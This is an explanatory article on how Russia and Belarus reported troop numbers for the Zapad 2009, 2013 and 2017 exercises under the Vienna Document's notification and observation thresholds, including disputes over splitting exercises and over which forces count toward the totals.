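# How Russia Declared the Size of Its Zapad Exercises: Underreporting, Splitting and the Vienna Document Thresholds

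## The Zapad exercises and the rules on announcing and observing them

Zapad (Russian for "West") is a series of large military exercises that Russia holds near its western borders. It has held them jointly with Belarus since 2009. For the September 2017 exercise, the two governments declared 12,700 troops. At 13,000, they would have had to invite observers from every other state in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Western governments thought the true number was several times higher. They had made similar complaints about Zapad 2009 and Zapad 2013, and did so again in 2021.

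The figure of 13,000 comes from the Vienna Document, an agreement under which OSCE states exchange information about their armed forces, notify each other of larger exercises and let foreign observers watch the largest. Much of the dispute over Zapad is about whether exercises that run side by side count as one, and whether airborne or interior troops belong in the total. Some recent laws on artificial intelligence apply only above a set amount of computation, which raises a similar question about what to include in the total.

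### The series

The Soviet army used the name Zapad for several exercises in the 1970s and 1980s in which it rehearsed a war against NATO in Europe. The best known, Zapad-81, involved at least 100,000 troops in September 1981. Russia revived the name in June 1999, the month NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia ended, and held the next Zapad exercise in 2009.

From 2010 the Russian armed forces rotated their main annual exercise among four military districts, so each district had its turn every four years. The exercises are named after the districts' locations: Vostok (East), Tsentr (Centre), Kavkaz (Caucasus) and Zapad (West). Zapad took place in 2013, 2017 and 2021. The war in Ukraine disrupted the rotation, but Russia and Belarus held Zapad 2025 on schedule.

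Belarus provides troops and training grounds. It has been in a Union State with Russia since 1999, and the two armies plan to fight as a joint regional grouping, which trains at Zapad. Training in Belarus also brings the exercise up to the borders of Ukraine and of the NATO members Poland, Lithuania and Latvia.

Neighbours care about the size of such an exercise because its early stages look like those of an attack. In both cases, troops leave their barracks with tanks and ammunition and gather near a border. In a 2010 article on reforming the Vienna Document, the OSCE traced the document's origins to the Cold War fear that NATO or the Warsaw Pact might turn one of its periodic exercises into a surprise attack. That fear has outlived the Cold War, and in February 2022 Russian troops who had come to Belarus for an exercise crossed from there into Ukraine.

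### From Helsinki to Vienna

The OSCE has 57 participating states in North America, Europe and Central Asia, including Russia and Belarus. It began in the 1970s as the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, a forum for negotiation between the two Cold War blocs and the neutral countries.

Its first rules on exercises came in the *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament*, part of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. States agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops 21 days ahead. They described the measure as voluntary, and each host could decide whether to invite observers. For the Soviet Union, the measure covered only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers, which left out most of its territory.

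Negotiators met in Stockholm from 1984 to write stricter rules. According to the short history in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, the two sides spent the first eighteen months arguing over the conference's purpose. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted general declarations, while NATO wanted concrete measures. A substantial agreement seemed possible only in the late summer of 1986, when Moscow signalled that it would accept inspectors on its territory. Under the Stockholm rules, states had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers once an exercise reached 17,000 troops. The rules now covered the Soviet Union as far as the Ural Mountains.

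The first Vienna Document followed in 1990. It added a yearly exchange of information about states' forces but kept the observation threshold at 17,000 troops, according to the copy held by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In 1992 the states cut the thresholds to their present level. FAS's copy of that year's text requires notification at 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and observation at 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. According to the OSCE's 2010 article, the new observation threshold partly reflected the smaller armies that emerged from the break-up of the Soviet Union. The states added further criteria in 1994, and by 1999 the criteria included armoured vehicles and artillery.

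| Text | Announcement | Invitation of observers | Exercises above 40,000 troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | above 25,000 troops, 21 days ahead | voluntary | no special rule |
| Stockholm, 1986 | from 13,000 troops, 42 days ahead | from 17,000 troops | only if announced a year ahead |
| Vienna, 1992 | from 9,000 troops, 42 days ahead | from 13,000 troops | one in two calendar years |
| Vienna, 1999 | from 9,000 troops, 42 days ahead | from 13,000 troops | one in three calendar years |

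The current version of the Vienna Document dates from 2011, and its negotiators did not change the troop thresholds. The OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation conceded in *Vienna Document 2011*, an article on the revision, that the thresholds still reflected the Europe of 1992. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) again gave 9,000 and 13,000 as the figures in force and announced a draft resolution to lower them.

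The rules had become much tighter on paper since 1975, but armies and their exercises had also shrunk. By 2010 the OSCE noted that modern exercises normally stayed below even the notification threshold. It added that the deployments before the war between Russia and Georgia in August 2008 had been too small to require an invitation to observers. A state planning a medium-sized exercise therefore has considerable room to stay under the limits without manipulating the count. Zapad is unusual because even its official figures come close to the limits.

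All versions of the Vienna Document are politically binding but are not treaties, so no court can hear a complaint and no fixed penalty follows a breach. A state that doubts another's figures can ask for clarification, raise the matter at a yearly meeting on implementation or take it to other OSCE bodies. The OSCE has presented the lack of legal force as an advantage, since governments could revise the text three times between 1990 and 1999 without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. The PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, counts the document among the few existing mechanisms of political and military co-operation in Europe.

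### What a state must announce

The exact rules appear in OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999), whose thresholds carried over into the 2011 version. A state must notify all the others in writing at least 42 days before an exercise starts, if at any time the exercise will involve at least:

- 9,000 troops, including support troops; or
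- 250 battle tanks; or
- 500 armoured combat vehicles, such as personnel carriers and infantry fighting vehicles; or
- 250 guns, a group in which the document includes mortars and multiple rocket launchers, all of 100 mm calibre or more.

Reaching any one of the four thresholds is enough, subject to two conditions. The forces must form a division or at least two brigades or regiments, though these need not belong to the same division. They must also be land forces taking part in the same exercise under a single operational command. Amphibious, helicopter-borne and airborne troops count as land forces. Ships and aircraft do not add to the troop total, and naval and air forces that exercise on their own fall outside the document, according to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *The Vienna Document*. Exercises that commanders call without warning their own troops are exempt from the 42-day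 notice requirement, and the state announces them when they begin.

Amphibious landings, helicopter landings and parachute assaults have lower thresholds, because even a small force can open an attack that way. States must announce them if they involve at least 3,000 troops and invite observers if they involve at least 3,500.

For ordinary exercises, the observation threshold is 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 guns. The notification threshold is lower, at 9,000 troops, so neighbours learn of an exercise with between 9,000 and 13,000 troops but have no automatic right to watch it. The declared figure for Zapad 2017 was near the top of that range. That troop number obliged Russia and Belarus to announce the exercise but not to invite observers. The two thresholds differ by only 50 for tanks and are the same for armoured combat vehicles and guns. A planner who wants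 to keep observers away must therefore limit equipment as well as troops, and 500 armoured combat vehicles is not a large number for a mechanised force of 13,000.

The notification form gives the exercise's name, purpose, dates and area, and the level of command in charge. It lists the number of troops from each state, the participating units down to brigade or regiment, and the numbers of tanks, armoured vehicles, guns and helicopters. The final entry covers the exercise's relationship to other notifiable activities, so the form does not require a state to mention a companion exercise below the notification threshold.

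These duties apply only in the zone of application, which covers all of Europe, its adjoining seas and air space, and the former Soviet republics of Central Asia, which accepted the rules in letters of January 1992. In Russia the zone ends at the Urals, so Russia can hold Vostok exercises of any size in Siberia and the Far East without notifying anyone. Zapad and Kavkaz take place inside the zone. If Russia brings in 9,000 or more troops from outside the zone to join a notifiable exercise or to concentrate, their arrival is itself notifiable.

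Zapad also has two hosts, Russia and Belarus, which complicates notification. The state on whose territory an exercise takes place must announce it, even if its own troops do not take part. A visiting state must send a separate notification if its contribution reaches the threshold. Belarus is therefore responsible for the part of Zapad on its territory and Russia for the rest, and each has its own obligations to observers and inspectors.

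### What observers and inspectors may see

When an exercise reaches the observation threshold, each OSCE state may send two observers, so more than a hundred people could attend. They have the same immunities as diplomats. At the start, the host must brief them on the purpose and phases of the exercise and give them a map at a scale of 1:250,000 or finer. It must then brief them at least once a day and show them combat and support units from every participating division-sized formation. Observers may talk to commanders and soldiers, and may bring their own binoculars, cameras and night-vision devices if the host approves the equipment. The host should also fly them over the area if it can. Their visit lasts from when the exercise reaches the threshold until it finally drops below it.

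Host officers guide the observers throughout and may keep them out of restricted sites. Observers cannot count 13,000 soldiers from a viewing stand, but one declared purpose of the visit is to confirm that the exercise matches its notification. A trained officer who has met units from every division over several days has a fair chance of noticing if the official total is wrong by a factor of two or three.

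Foreign governments can still request an inspection of an exercise below the threshold. An inspecting state sends its request between 36 hours and five days before its team plans to enter the country. The host must reply within 24 hours and let the team in within 36 hours of the request. Unlike an invitation to observers, an inspection does not depend on the declared figure, because inspectors may go wherever their government believes a notifiable exercise is under way. They may inspect from the ground, the air or both. Except in cases of *force majeure*, the host can refuse only if it has used up its inspection quota.

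Inspections are limited in size, length, area and number. A team can have at most four members, who may split into two groups, and must finish within 48 hours of reaching the area it has named. That area can be no larger than a single army would need for an exercise, whereas Zapad is spread over training grounds in two countries. A host country has to accept only three inspections per calendar year, and no more than one from the same state. The OSCE complained in 2010 that governments rushed to use these inspections early in the year, leaving none for later. This makes it harder to inspect Zapad, which takes place in September.

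| | Observation | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | from 13,000 troops or the equipment limits | on request, within the host's quota |
| People | two from each state | four in all |
| Duration | while the exercise is above the threshold | 48 hours |
| Number per year | every exercise above the threshold | three per host |

Two other provisions help governments to judge an exercise from a distance. By 15 December each year, every state sends the others a list of its units down to brigade and regiment, with their authorised peacetime strength and major weapons. A government that identifies the units at an exercise can add up those strengths to make its own estimate of the exercise's size, known as an order-of-battle count. This estimate can be too high because a brigade may send only one battalion. A state worried about unusual and unscheduled troop movements can also demand an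 explanation within 48 hours and then call a meeting, but an exercise that has been on the calendar for a year does not easily fit that description.

### The limits on large exercises

Declaring a small number also keeps an exercise clear of the limits on large ones, an advantage that gets less attention than the absence of observers. Under the Stockholm Document, states could hold exercises of any size if they announced them a year ahead for more than 40,000 troops and two years ahead for more than 75,000. The 1990 text also required early announcement above 40,000 but set no cap. Caps came in 1992, and the 1999 text has a stricter version. It allows a state only one exercise in three calendar years with more than 40,000 troops, 900 tanks, 2,000 armoured combat vehicles or 900 guns.

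Smaller exercises also have quotas. In one calendar year a state may hold up to six exercises of between 13,000 and 40,000 troops, of which no more than three may exceed 25,000. It may not run more than three exercises above 13,000 at the same time. These quotas are generous, and Russia could have declared 20,000 or 30,000 troops for Zapad without exceeding them. In that range, the only real consequence of declaring an honest figure is that observers come.

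The Vienna Document sets extra requirements for exercises of more than 40,000 troops. If Russia had wanted to declare 50,000 troops for Zapad 2017, it would have had to give the other states preliminary information on the exercise's purpose, area and size by 15 November 2015, almost two years ahead, and then enter the exercise in the annual calendar by 15 November 2016. A state that misses either deadline is not allowed to hold the exercise at that size.

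The rotation among the military districts makes the cap even harder to comply with. Zapad alone would comply, since it takes place only once every four years. But Kavkaz, held the year before Zapad, is also inside the zone of application, and Tsentr, held two years before Zapad, is hosted by a district that lies partly west of the Urals. If Russia declared more than 40,000 troops for Zapad, it would have to keep both other exercises below that figure within the zone or give up the cycle.

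## What counts as one exercise, and the case of Zapad 2009

The Vienna Document's thresholds and quotas apply to each exercise separately, so a state's duties depend on where one exercise ends and the next begins. Paragraphs 40 and 40.1 set out what counts as one exercise, but they don't define their main terms. This mattered in autumn 2009, when Russia held Zapad alongside another large exercise, Ladoga, and NATO's military staff suspected that it had split one operation into several exercises to keep observers away.

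### The wording of paragraphs 40 and 40.1

Paragraph 40 of the Vienna Document 1999, the version in force in 2009, covers activities "in the field, conducted as a single activity in the zone of application". Paragraph 40.1 adds that land forces must be engaged "in the same exercise activity conducted under a single operational command". A state has to count all the troops in an activity that meets this description and compare the total with the thresholds.

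The words "in the field" most naturally mean that troops have left their barracks to train on the ground. That would exclude an exercise in which only headquarters take part, using maps and computers, even if they direct an imaginary army of 50,000. In large Russian exercises, headquarters plan the movements of whole armies while a smaller number of real units carry out parts of the plan. A general can therefore say that an army took part even though few of its soldiers moved.

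The Vienna Document's unit of counting is the "single activity". Paragraph 40 includes activities in which other states' forces take part, so Russian and Belarusian troops in one exercise belong in one total. The document does not explain how to tell one activity from two. Its only guidance is in paragraph 40.1, which requires both a shared exercise and a shared command.

There is no definition of "the same exercise activity" either, but the notification form suggests what the drafters meant. It has entries for one overall name, purpose and pair of dates, and for the dates, area and tactical purpose of each phase. Its examples of phases include the transfer of forces, the active exercise and recovery. Phases with different dates, places and tasks can therefore belong to the same exercise.

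It is unclear how far up the chain of command the "single operational command" can be. All units of a national army share a superior, even if only the defence minister or the president, so the phrase would exclude nothing if any shared superior counted. The form for the annual calendar of exercises is a little more precise. It has an entry for the "direct operational command" under which the exercise will take place, which suggests the headquarters that runs it.

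Finally, an exercise reaches a threshold if it involves the stated number of troops "at any time during the activity", so the relevant figure is the peak, not the total number who take part. Suppose that 8,000 soldiers train for a week and leave, and then another 8,000 replace them. The exercise trains 16,000 soldiers but never involves more than 8,000 at once, so it stays below the notification threshold. If the second group arrives a day before the first leaves, the exercise involves 16,000 soldiers that day, and the state must announce it and invite observers. The rule on the length of observers' visits fits this reading, since it allows for troop numbers that rise above the threshold and fall below it more than once.

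### The American reading

US military guidance issued in 2022 fills part of the gap. It treats an activity as single if it is self-contained and takes place under the headquarters that assigns missions to the forces involved. Each exercise in a series counts separately. On this reading, the relevant commander is the one who tells units what to do in the exercise, not a higher authority that approves the plan or follows its progress.

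The guidance binds only US forces. Every OSCE state has to interpret the Vienna Document for itself, and the United States has issued instructions on it for decades. An earlier Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, on the 1999 text, replaced a December 2003 version and refers to a 1991 memorandum. The 2022 reading still has some bearing on a dispute with Russia, because a government that counts each of its own exercises separately cannot easily object to another government doing so just because the exercises form a series. It can object if the exercises were not self-contained, or if one headquarters assigned the missions in all of them.

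### Underreporting, splitting and exclusion

A declared figure can be too low for different reasons. The simplest is underreporting, where a state declares, for example, 12,000 troops for an exercise and 20,000 take part. In splitting, the state presents one operation as two or more exercises, each under a threshold, though it may report every soldier truthfully. In exclusion, it leaves out whole categories of participants, such as airborne or interior troops, claiming that they do not belong in the count, and reports the rest correctly.

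Each charge needs different evidence. An inspector who counts the soldiers at a training ground can expose underreporting but not splitting. To show splitting, a critic needs evidence about planning and command, such as orders from one headquarters to units in both exercises. In a dispute over exclusion, the two sides may agree on who was there and disagree only about who counts. States can also combine the methods. An analyst who finds 40,000 troops where the official figure was 12,000 cannot tell from the total alone which methods produced the difference.

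Critics often fail to distinguish underreporting from splitting. *NATO Review*, a magazine published by NATO, accused Russia of splitting in a December 2017 article on that year's Zapad. The article argued that Russia "compartmentalises" its large exercises in the west and south into pieces small enough to avoid the Vienna Document's requirements. Its main evidence is a table of official figures, in which Russia announced 100,000 troops for Vostok in 2014 but only 12,500 for Kavkaz in 2016. The table would look much the same if Russia had underreported its troops instead.

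### Four ways to split an exercise

The easiest method is to split an exercise by name. The plan, commander and troops stay the same, but the state gives the northern and southern halves different titles. Paragraph 40.1 does not make the name decisive, so the state's duties stay the same if the two halves share a purpose and a headquarters.

A state can also split an exercise by command, with a separate headquarters in charge of each part. This kind of split bears directly on the definition of a single exercise and is harder to challenge. Russia made this easier in December 2014, when it gave its Northern Fleet its own joint strategic command. According to *NATO Review*, this created an administrative divide between major components of Russia's exercises in the west.

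When an exercise has more than one host, each may try to split it by territory and compare only the part on its own soil with the thresholds. For Zapad 2017, the official figures were 10,200 troops in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia, and Russia declined to send a notification because so few would train on its territory. The natural reading of the Vienna Document, however, is that both hosts compare the combined total with the threshold and each send a notification. A host's duty to notify does not depend on the size of its own contingent, and paragraph 40 counts the activity across the whole zone of application. The combined official total in 2017 was still below 13,000, the threshold for inviting observers, so the split let Russia avoid notifying but did not affect whether observers had to be invited.

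The fourth method is to split an exercise by date, so that its parts follow one another. Because the thresholds apply to an exercise's peak size, this can work even if everyone agrees that the parts belong to one exercise. A state also need not invite observers to an exercise called without warning to the troops unless it lasts longer than 72 hours, so it could run several three-day alerts in a row, announcing each as it began, without inviting anyone.

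In a hypothetical case, State A plans an exercise with 24,000 troops at its peak, half on its own territory and half on that of an ally, State B. If the two governments declare it as one exercise, they must enter it in their annual calendars, announce it and invite observers, and it counts towards their yearly quotas. The table shows how these obligations change if they divide it.

| Division | What the governments declare | Duties they accept | Duties on the natural reading of the text |
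|---|---|---|---|
| None | one exercise of 24,000 | notification and observers | the same |
| By name | two exercises of 12,000 under one headquarters | two notifications, no observers | notification and observers for one exercise of 24,000 |
| By command | three exercises of 8,000, each with its own headquarters | none | none, if each headquarters really runs its exercise independently |
| By territory | 12,000 in A and 12,000 in B | one notification from each, no observers | notification and observers for one exercise of 24,000 |
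| By date | three successive groups of 8,000 | none | none, if the groups never overlap |

The number of parts also matters. Two exercises of 12,000 troops are both notifiable, so neighbours at least learn from the notifications that the two are connected, but three exercises of 8,000 do not appear in the annual calendar. Splitting avoids observation only if each part also falls below the equipment thresholds. If the original force had 600 tanks, each half would have 300 and would require observers regardless of its troop numbers.

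Planners can give parts of an exercise different names or hold them on different sides of a border without reducing its training value, but neither makes them separate exercises under the Vienna Document. Separate commands or separate dates can legitimately take an exercise below the thresholds, but they limit what the troops can practise. Three headquarters that work independently cannot rehearse an operation by 24,000 troops, and groups that exercise one after another never practise fighting together. A state that wants to rehearse the full operation and still declare small numbers has to divide the command on paper while a higher headquarters quietly directs the whole exercise. Foreign governments would then see the units but not the orders from that headquarters.

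### Kavkaz, Ladoga and Zapad in 2009

Between June and September 2009 Russia held three large exercises while it was reorganising its army into brigades. Kavkaz ran from 29 June to 10 July. According to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2009), every brigade in the North Caucasus military district took part, along with Russia's naval forces in the Black Sea and the Caspian. Ladoga began in north-western Russia on 10 August. Zapad began on 8 September in Belarus and in Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania. Ladoga and Zapad both finished in the last days of September.

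Officially these were three separate exercises, but Lieutenant-General Sergey Skokov, chief of the main staff of the Russian ground forces, described them as parts of strategic manoeuvres called "Osen 2009" (Autumn 2009), according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Zapad 2009 Rehearses Countering a NATO Attack on Belarus* (2009). Belarus invited observers to Zapad from neighbouring Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine.

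The Estonian analyst Kaarel Kaas (2009), in *Words and Steel*, an article published while the exercises were under way, argued that Zapad and Ladoga were best understood as one exercise. His reasoning was mainly geographical. Forces in Belarus and Kaliningrad could cut the Baltic states off from the rest of NATO, while Ladoga, with a front about 1,500 kilometres long, would cover the northern flank near Scandinavia. The timing also fitted, as Ladoga's active phase lasted from 22 to 28 September and Zapad's from 23 to 29 September. Kaas thought that Moscow had officially separated them for political reasons, because a single exercise stretching from Belarus to the Arctic would have been conspicuous and exceeded 13,000 troops.

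NATO's International Military Staff reached a similar but more cautious view and briefed the North Atlantic Council, where the allied governments meet, on 18 November 2009. Five days later the US Mission to NATO reported the briefing to Washington in a secret cable, since leaked in the *Cablegate* collection (2009). The staff put Ladoga at 15,000 Russian troops and Zapad at 7,000 Belarusians and 11,000 Russians. They said both exercises belonged to one scenario, in which Russia and Belarus repelled an attack from Poland and Lithuania, and that Russia had carried it out as a series of exercises, "possibly" to stay below the threshold for observers. They also assessed that the exercises had shared a command centre. Several allies criticised the absence of observers but disagreed over whether Russia had broken the Vienna Document.

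Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Belarus and Russia Prepare Zapad 2013 Military Exercise* (2013) later presented this suspicion as fact. It stated, without new evidence, that Russia had split Zapad and Ladoga to get round the reporting requirements.

### Why the figures for 2009 disagree

A Swedish count puts Kavkaz, Ladoga and Zapad together at about 28,000 troops, fewer than the 33,000 in NATO's briefing for Ladoga and Zapad alone. In 2017, *NATO Review* estimated Zapad 2009 at 13,000. Even the official figure for Zapad differs between sources.

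| Figure | Zapad | Ladoga | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, in *NATO Review* | 11,900 | not given | Zapad only |
| Official, in Eurasia Daily Monitor | 12,500, including 6,000 Russians | not given | Zapad only |
| Official, in Kaas | just under 13,000, including about 5,000 Russians | about 7,000 | Zapad and Ladoga |
| NATO staff, 2009 | 18,000, including 11,000 Russians | 15,000 | Zapad and Ladoga |
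| Swedish count | not separate | not separate | about 28,000 for all three |
| Estimate in *NATO Review*, 2017 | 13,000 | not given | Zapad only |

The small differences among the official figures may come from rounding or from announcements at different dates. They don't affect the duty to invite observers, because all the figures are below 13,000. The gap between Russia's figures and the NATO staff's is more serious, and for Zapad it comes almost entirely from the count of Russian troops. The staff counted 7,000 Belarusians, close to the official 6,500 to 8,000, depending on the source. But they counted 11,000 Russians, while the official reports gave 5,000 or 6,000.

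One possible reason is that the staff counted everyone, including the ships' crews and airmen who fall outside the Vienna Document's total. The cable does not break the 11,000 down by service. Kaas tried to check the official figure against a list of the units involved. Two airborne divisions each sent a regiment, which Kaas put at about 3,000 troops together. Naval infantry (marines) from the Black Sea and Northern Fleets added 800 to 1,000. If the Russian contingent was 5,000, that left only about 1,000 for the Baltic Fleet's own marines, the tank crews, the railway troops and the staffs. Kaas concluded that the official numbers were not credible. The doubt is reasonable, but the list also includes sailors and airmen, whom Russia was entitled to leave out, and the strengths Kaas gives fall far short of 11,000.

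Russian officials also made much larger claims. RIA Novosti reported before Zapad that Russia would deploy two full-sized armies in Belarus, and Kaas cites Russian mentions of up to 60,000 troops. All later estimates are far lower. Most likely, the two armies took part mainly through their headquarters, with most of their soldiers represented only on the map. Those soldiers do not count because they were not "in the field".

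The Swedish total is lower than NATO's even though it covers an extra exercise. Subtracting the official figures for Zapad (12,500) and Ladoga (7,000) leaves about 8,500 troops for Kavkaz, which is plausible for an exercise in one military district. The Swedish count may therefore rest largely on Russia's own numbers. Even if all of Osen was a single activity, this is the wrong total to compare with a threshold, because Kavkaz ended a month before Ladoga began and its troops were never in the field at the same time as the rest.

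The 13,000 in *NATO Review* is the hardest figure to explain, since the alliance's own staff had counted 18,000 eight years earlier. The article gives no method for its estimates, and its table seems to mix different kinds of figures. For instance, it lists 40,000 troops for Kavkaz 2008, which is also the article's figure for the force that went into Georgia after that exercise had ended. The estimate of 13,000 for Zapad 2009 happens to equal the observation threshold. If it is correct, Russia was only just required to invite observers, and its official figure of 11,900 was about 8 per cent too low. That would make 2009 a far milder case of underreporting than the later exercises in the same table.

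### Was it one exercise?

Whether Zapad and Ladoga count as one exercise matters most if Russia's own figures are accepted. Counted separately, Zapad was below the observation threshold, and Ladoga, with about 7,000 troops, was below even the notification threshold. Zapad's notification did not have to mention Ladoga. Together they had around 19,500 troops, and their active phases overlapped from 23 to 28 September, so counting them as one exercise would have required Russia to invite observers.

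By the NATO staff's figures, Zapad had 18,000 troops and Ladoga had 15,000. Each would have required observers on its own, so splitting the operation in two could not have avoided that requirement. The staff's suspicion about Russia's motive makes sense only if Russia also underreported both exercises, or if several thousand of the troops belonged to services that do not count toward the threshold. The cable does not distinguish between these possibilities.

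There is fairly good evidence for a shared exercise activity. Zapad and Ladoga ran at the same time in neighbouring regions, the Baltic and Northern Fleets took part in both, and NATO's staff thought the two exercises followed one scenario. The common title "Osen" is weaker evidence, because it also covered Kavkaz. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor, Skokov linked the manoeuvres to threats from three directions: insurgents or terrorists in the south, a large conventional force in the east and a technologically advanced enemy in the west. A series that prepares an army for such different opponents is closer to a training programme than to a single operation. Under the American reading, belonging to the same series would not make Zapad and Ladoga one exercise.

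The evidence for a single command is the weaker part of the case. General Nikolai Makarov, chief of the General Staff, was in charge of Zapad, while General Vladimir Boldyrev, commander of the ground forces, was in charge of Ladoga. Makarov was senior to Boldyrev, but the chief of the General Staff would be senior in any Russian exercise. The best evidence for a single operational command is the shared command centre described in NATO's briefing. This evidence would be decisive if officers at the centre assigned missions to units in both exercises. If the two generals' staffs merely worked in the same place, or the General Staff used the centre to follow events, the exercises had separate commands. The cable records the NATO staff's assessment but not the evidence behind it.

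Russia also had a reason for holding separate exercises that was unrelated to observers. It was testing new brigades and a new command system, and an exercise in each region was a sensible way to do that. Russia may still have split the exercises deliberately, since the same arrangement could suit the training plan and keep foreign observers away. But the division into three exercises is not in itself evidence of evasion. Zapad and Ladoga probably belonged to one operational plan, but the public evidence does not establish that they had one operational command. The Vienna Document requires both for them to count as one exercise.

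Some analysts link exercises held years apart. Daivis Petraitis, an official at Lithuania's defence ministry, interprets Russian exercises since 1999 as tests of a single plan for a three-stage war. In his view, Russia tested the stages separately in the earlier years and tested all three in Zapad 2017. He also believes that Russia used the Zapad exercises of 2009 and 2017 to deceive and to send a message. His interpretation may describe Russian planning well, but it cannot serve as a rule for counting troops. Armies normally use exercises to rehearse parts of their war plans, and soldiers who trained in different years were not in the field at the same time.

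### Does a national control centre make every exercise one?

Russia has since built a National Defence Control Centre in Moscow, from which the General Staff can direct forces across the country. In *Russia Hit Multiple Targets With Zapad-2017*, Keir Giles (2018) argued that, strictly speaking, all future Russian exercises should therefore fall under the transparency rules automatically. He reasoned that the Vienna Document's chapter on observation applies to forces in the same exercise under a single operational command, and that Russia takes pride in the centre's ability to centralise operational command.

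The argument uses Russia's own publicity as evidence against it, and it would remove the need to prove who commanded what in each case. It would also stop Russia from splitting an exercise by command, because giving each part a new headquarters would not help if all the headquarters answered to the same centre in Moscow.

Giles's argument does not fit the American reading, however, under which the headquarters that counts is the one that assigns missions in a self-contained activity. A national centre that can command every unit may still let a district or fleet commander run an exercise while it monitors. The calendar's phrase "direct operational command" also supports the American reading. Giles's argument also covers only half of the definition. Two brigades on opposite sides of European Russia may both report to Moscow, but if one is practising river crossings and the other is guarding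 an airfield in an unrelated drill, they are not in the same exercise activity. A small exercise remains below the thresholds, whoever commands it, unless there is a separate reason to add it to others.

If sharing a central headquarters were enough to make activities one exercise, a NATO member with a national operations centre would also have to add up everything its army was doing in a given week. Giles similarly warns in the same article against treating all military activity in Russia during the exercise period as part of Zapad, because that method would turn many small, unrelated NATO exercises into one coordinated whole.

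NATO came close to that position after Zapad 2017. Its spokesperson, Oana Lungescu, said that the activities across Russia that month "together constituted a single strategic exercise". A *NATO Review* article supported this by noting that the events, which included air defence, naval battles and missile launches in several military districts, resembled how Russia would fight a war with the alliance. But the article accepted that some of the intercontinental missile launches may have been unrelated to Zapad, since the missiles needed routine service-life tests.

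The control centre could still provide good evidence in a particular case. If its officers gave units in two named exercises their missions, as parts of the same plan and on the same days, the two would count as one even under the American reading. But this is hard for foreign governments to find out. As Giles notes, an outsider without a seat on the planning committee will always struggle to determine which of the activities across Russia belong to Zapad.

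## Who counts as taking part: Zapad 2013

Published totals for Zapad 2013 range from 11,920 troops to more than 90,000. NATO's magazine gives 11,920 as the Russian figure and 90,000 as an estimate, but does not explain who is included in either number. Some totals include only one half of the exercise. Others add sailors, airmen, railway troops and the armed units of Russia's interior ministry. The Vienna Document does not count all of these personnel.

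### The declared figures

Early plans were for 9,000 troops, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor. RIA Novosti's *13,000 Troops to Take Part in Russia-Belarus Exercise* (2013) reported that in July 2013 a spokesman for Russia's General Staff said about 13,000 would take part, 2,500 of them Russian and 10,400 Belarusian. The risk-analysis firm RANE treated nearly 13,000 as the size of the whole exercise. On 16 September, Interfax's *Russia, Belarus getting ready for joint "strategic" military exercise* (2013) still put the Russian contingent at 2,520.

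When the exercise began four days later, RIA Novosti's *Russia, Belarus Begin Strategic Biannual Exercises* (2013) gave about 12,000 Russians, almost 10,000 more than the earlier figure. The earlier figure covered only the Russians who trained in Belarus, and the later one added those in Kaliningrad.

In its notification to the OSCE, Russia gave a separate figure for each territory. Pauli Järvenpää, a former head of the defence policy department at Finland's defence ministry, lists these figures in *Zapad-2013* (2014), a study for the Jamestown Foundation. He took them from a summary that a Russian general presented to the OSCE a month after the exercise.

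| | Belarus | Kaliningrad | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian troops | 2,500 | 9,200 | 11,700 |
| Belarusian troops | 10,400 | 200 | 10,600 |
| All troops | 12,900 | 9,400 | 22,300 |
| Tanks | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Other armoured vehicles | 280 | 170 | 450 |
| Aircraft and helicopters | 52 | 40 | 92 |

The combined total was public. *‘West 2013’* (2013), by the Warsaw research institute OSW, gives almost the same numbers, and The Moscow Times' *Russia and Belarus Hold Joint War Games* (2013) also reported more than 22,000 troops.

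The figure of 11,920 in *NATO Review* is almost certainly the sum of the 9,400 troops in Kaliningrad and the 2,520 Russians in Belarus. If so, it leaves out the 10,400 Belarusians who trained at home, and the official total that the magazine compares with 90,000 is too low by almost half.

The Belarusian defence ministry said that 12,900 troops would take part on Belarusian territory and that it was sending some 200 more to Russia, according to the state news agency BelTA (2013). It also stated that the exercise did not exceed the level for mandatory observation, which is true if the total is 12,900, 100 below the limit, but not if it is 22,300.

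The equipment stayed under the limits. The declared number of armoured combat vehicles was 450, and the threshold was 500. Press reports of more than 500 armoured vehicles included the 80 tanks, which count separately.

### Soldiers, sailors and airmen

The units on the named ranges in Belarus and Kaliningrad were land forces in the field, so they belong in the total. The Swedish analysts Jörgen Elfving and Peter Mattsson listed them, mainly from Russian and Belarusian media, for Zdanavičius and Czekaj's essay collection *Russia's Zapad 2013 Military Exercise* (2015). They judged that most brigades and divisions on the list sent only a battalion or another smaller element.

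Reservists count like other soldiers once they serve in a participating land unit. Elfving and Mattsson found that 700 of the Russians in Belarus were reservists, but the declared 2,500 presumably already included them. Russia also called up about 2,000 people in the Leningrad region, though the defence ministry put the number at 1,500. They joined units that trained near St Petersburg, so they count only if the drills there were part of Zapad.

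Airborne troops count too, and Russia used fewer of them than its plans suggested. It planned to drop a company and six infantry fighting vehicles into Kaliningrad, but cancelled the drop because of strong wind. A battalion of Russian marines and a Belarusian battalion of about 200 landed there from the sea, well below the separate threshold of 3,500 for landings. Helicopters landed 300 paratroopers on the Barents Sea coast, and a battalion exercised around Tula and Ryazan, south-east of Moscow. Järvenpää also reports an airlift of most of a regiment to Pskov, near the Estonian border. Leaving out all these troops would change the total by a few thousand at most.

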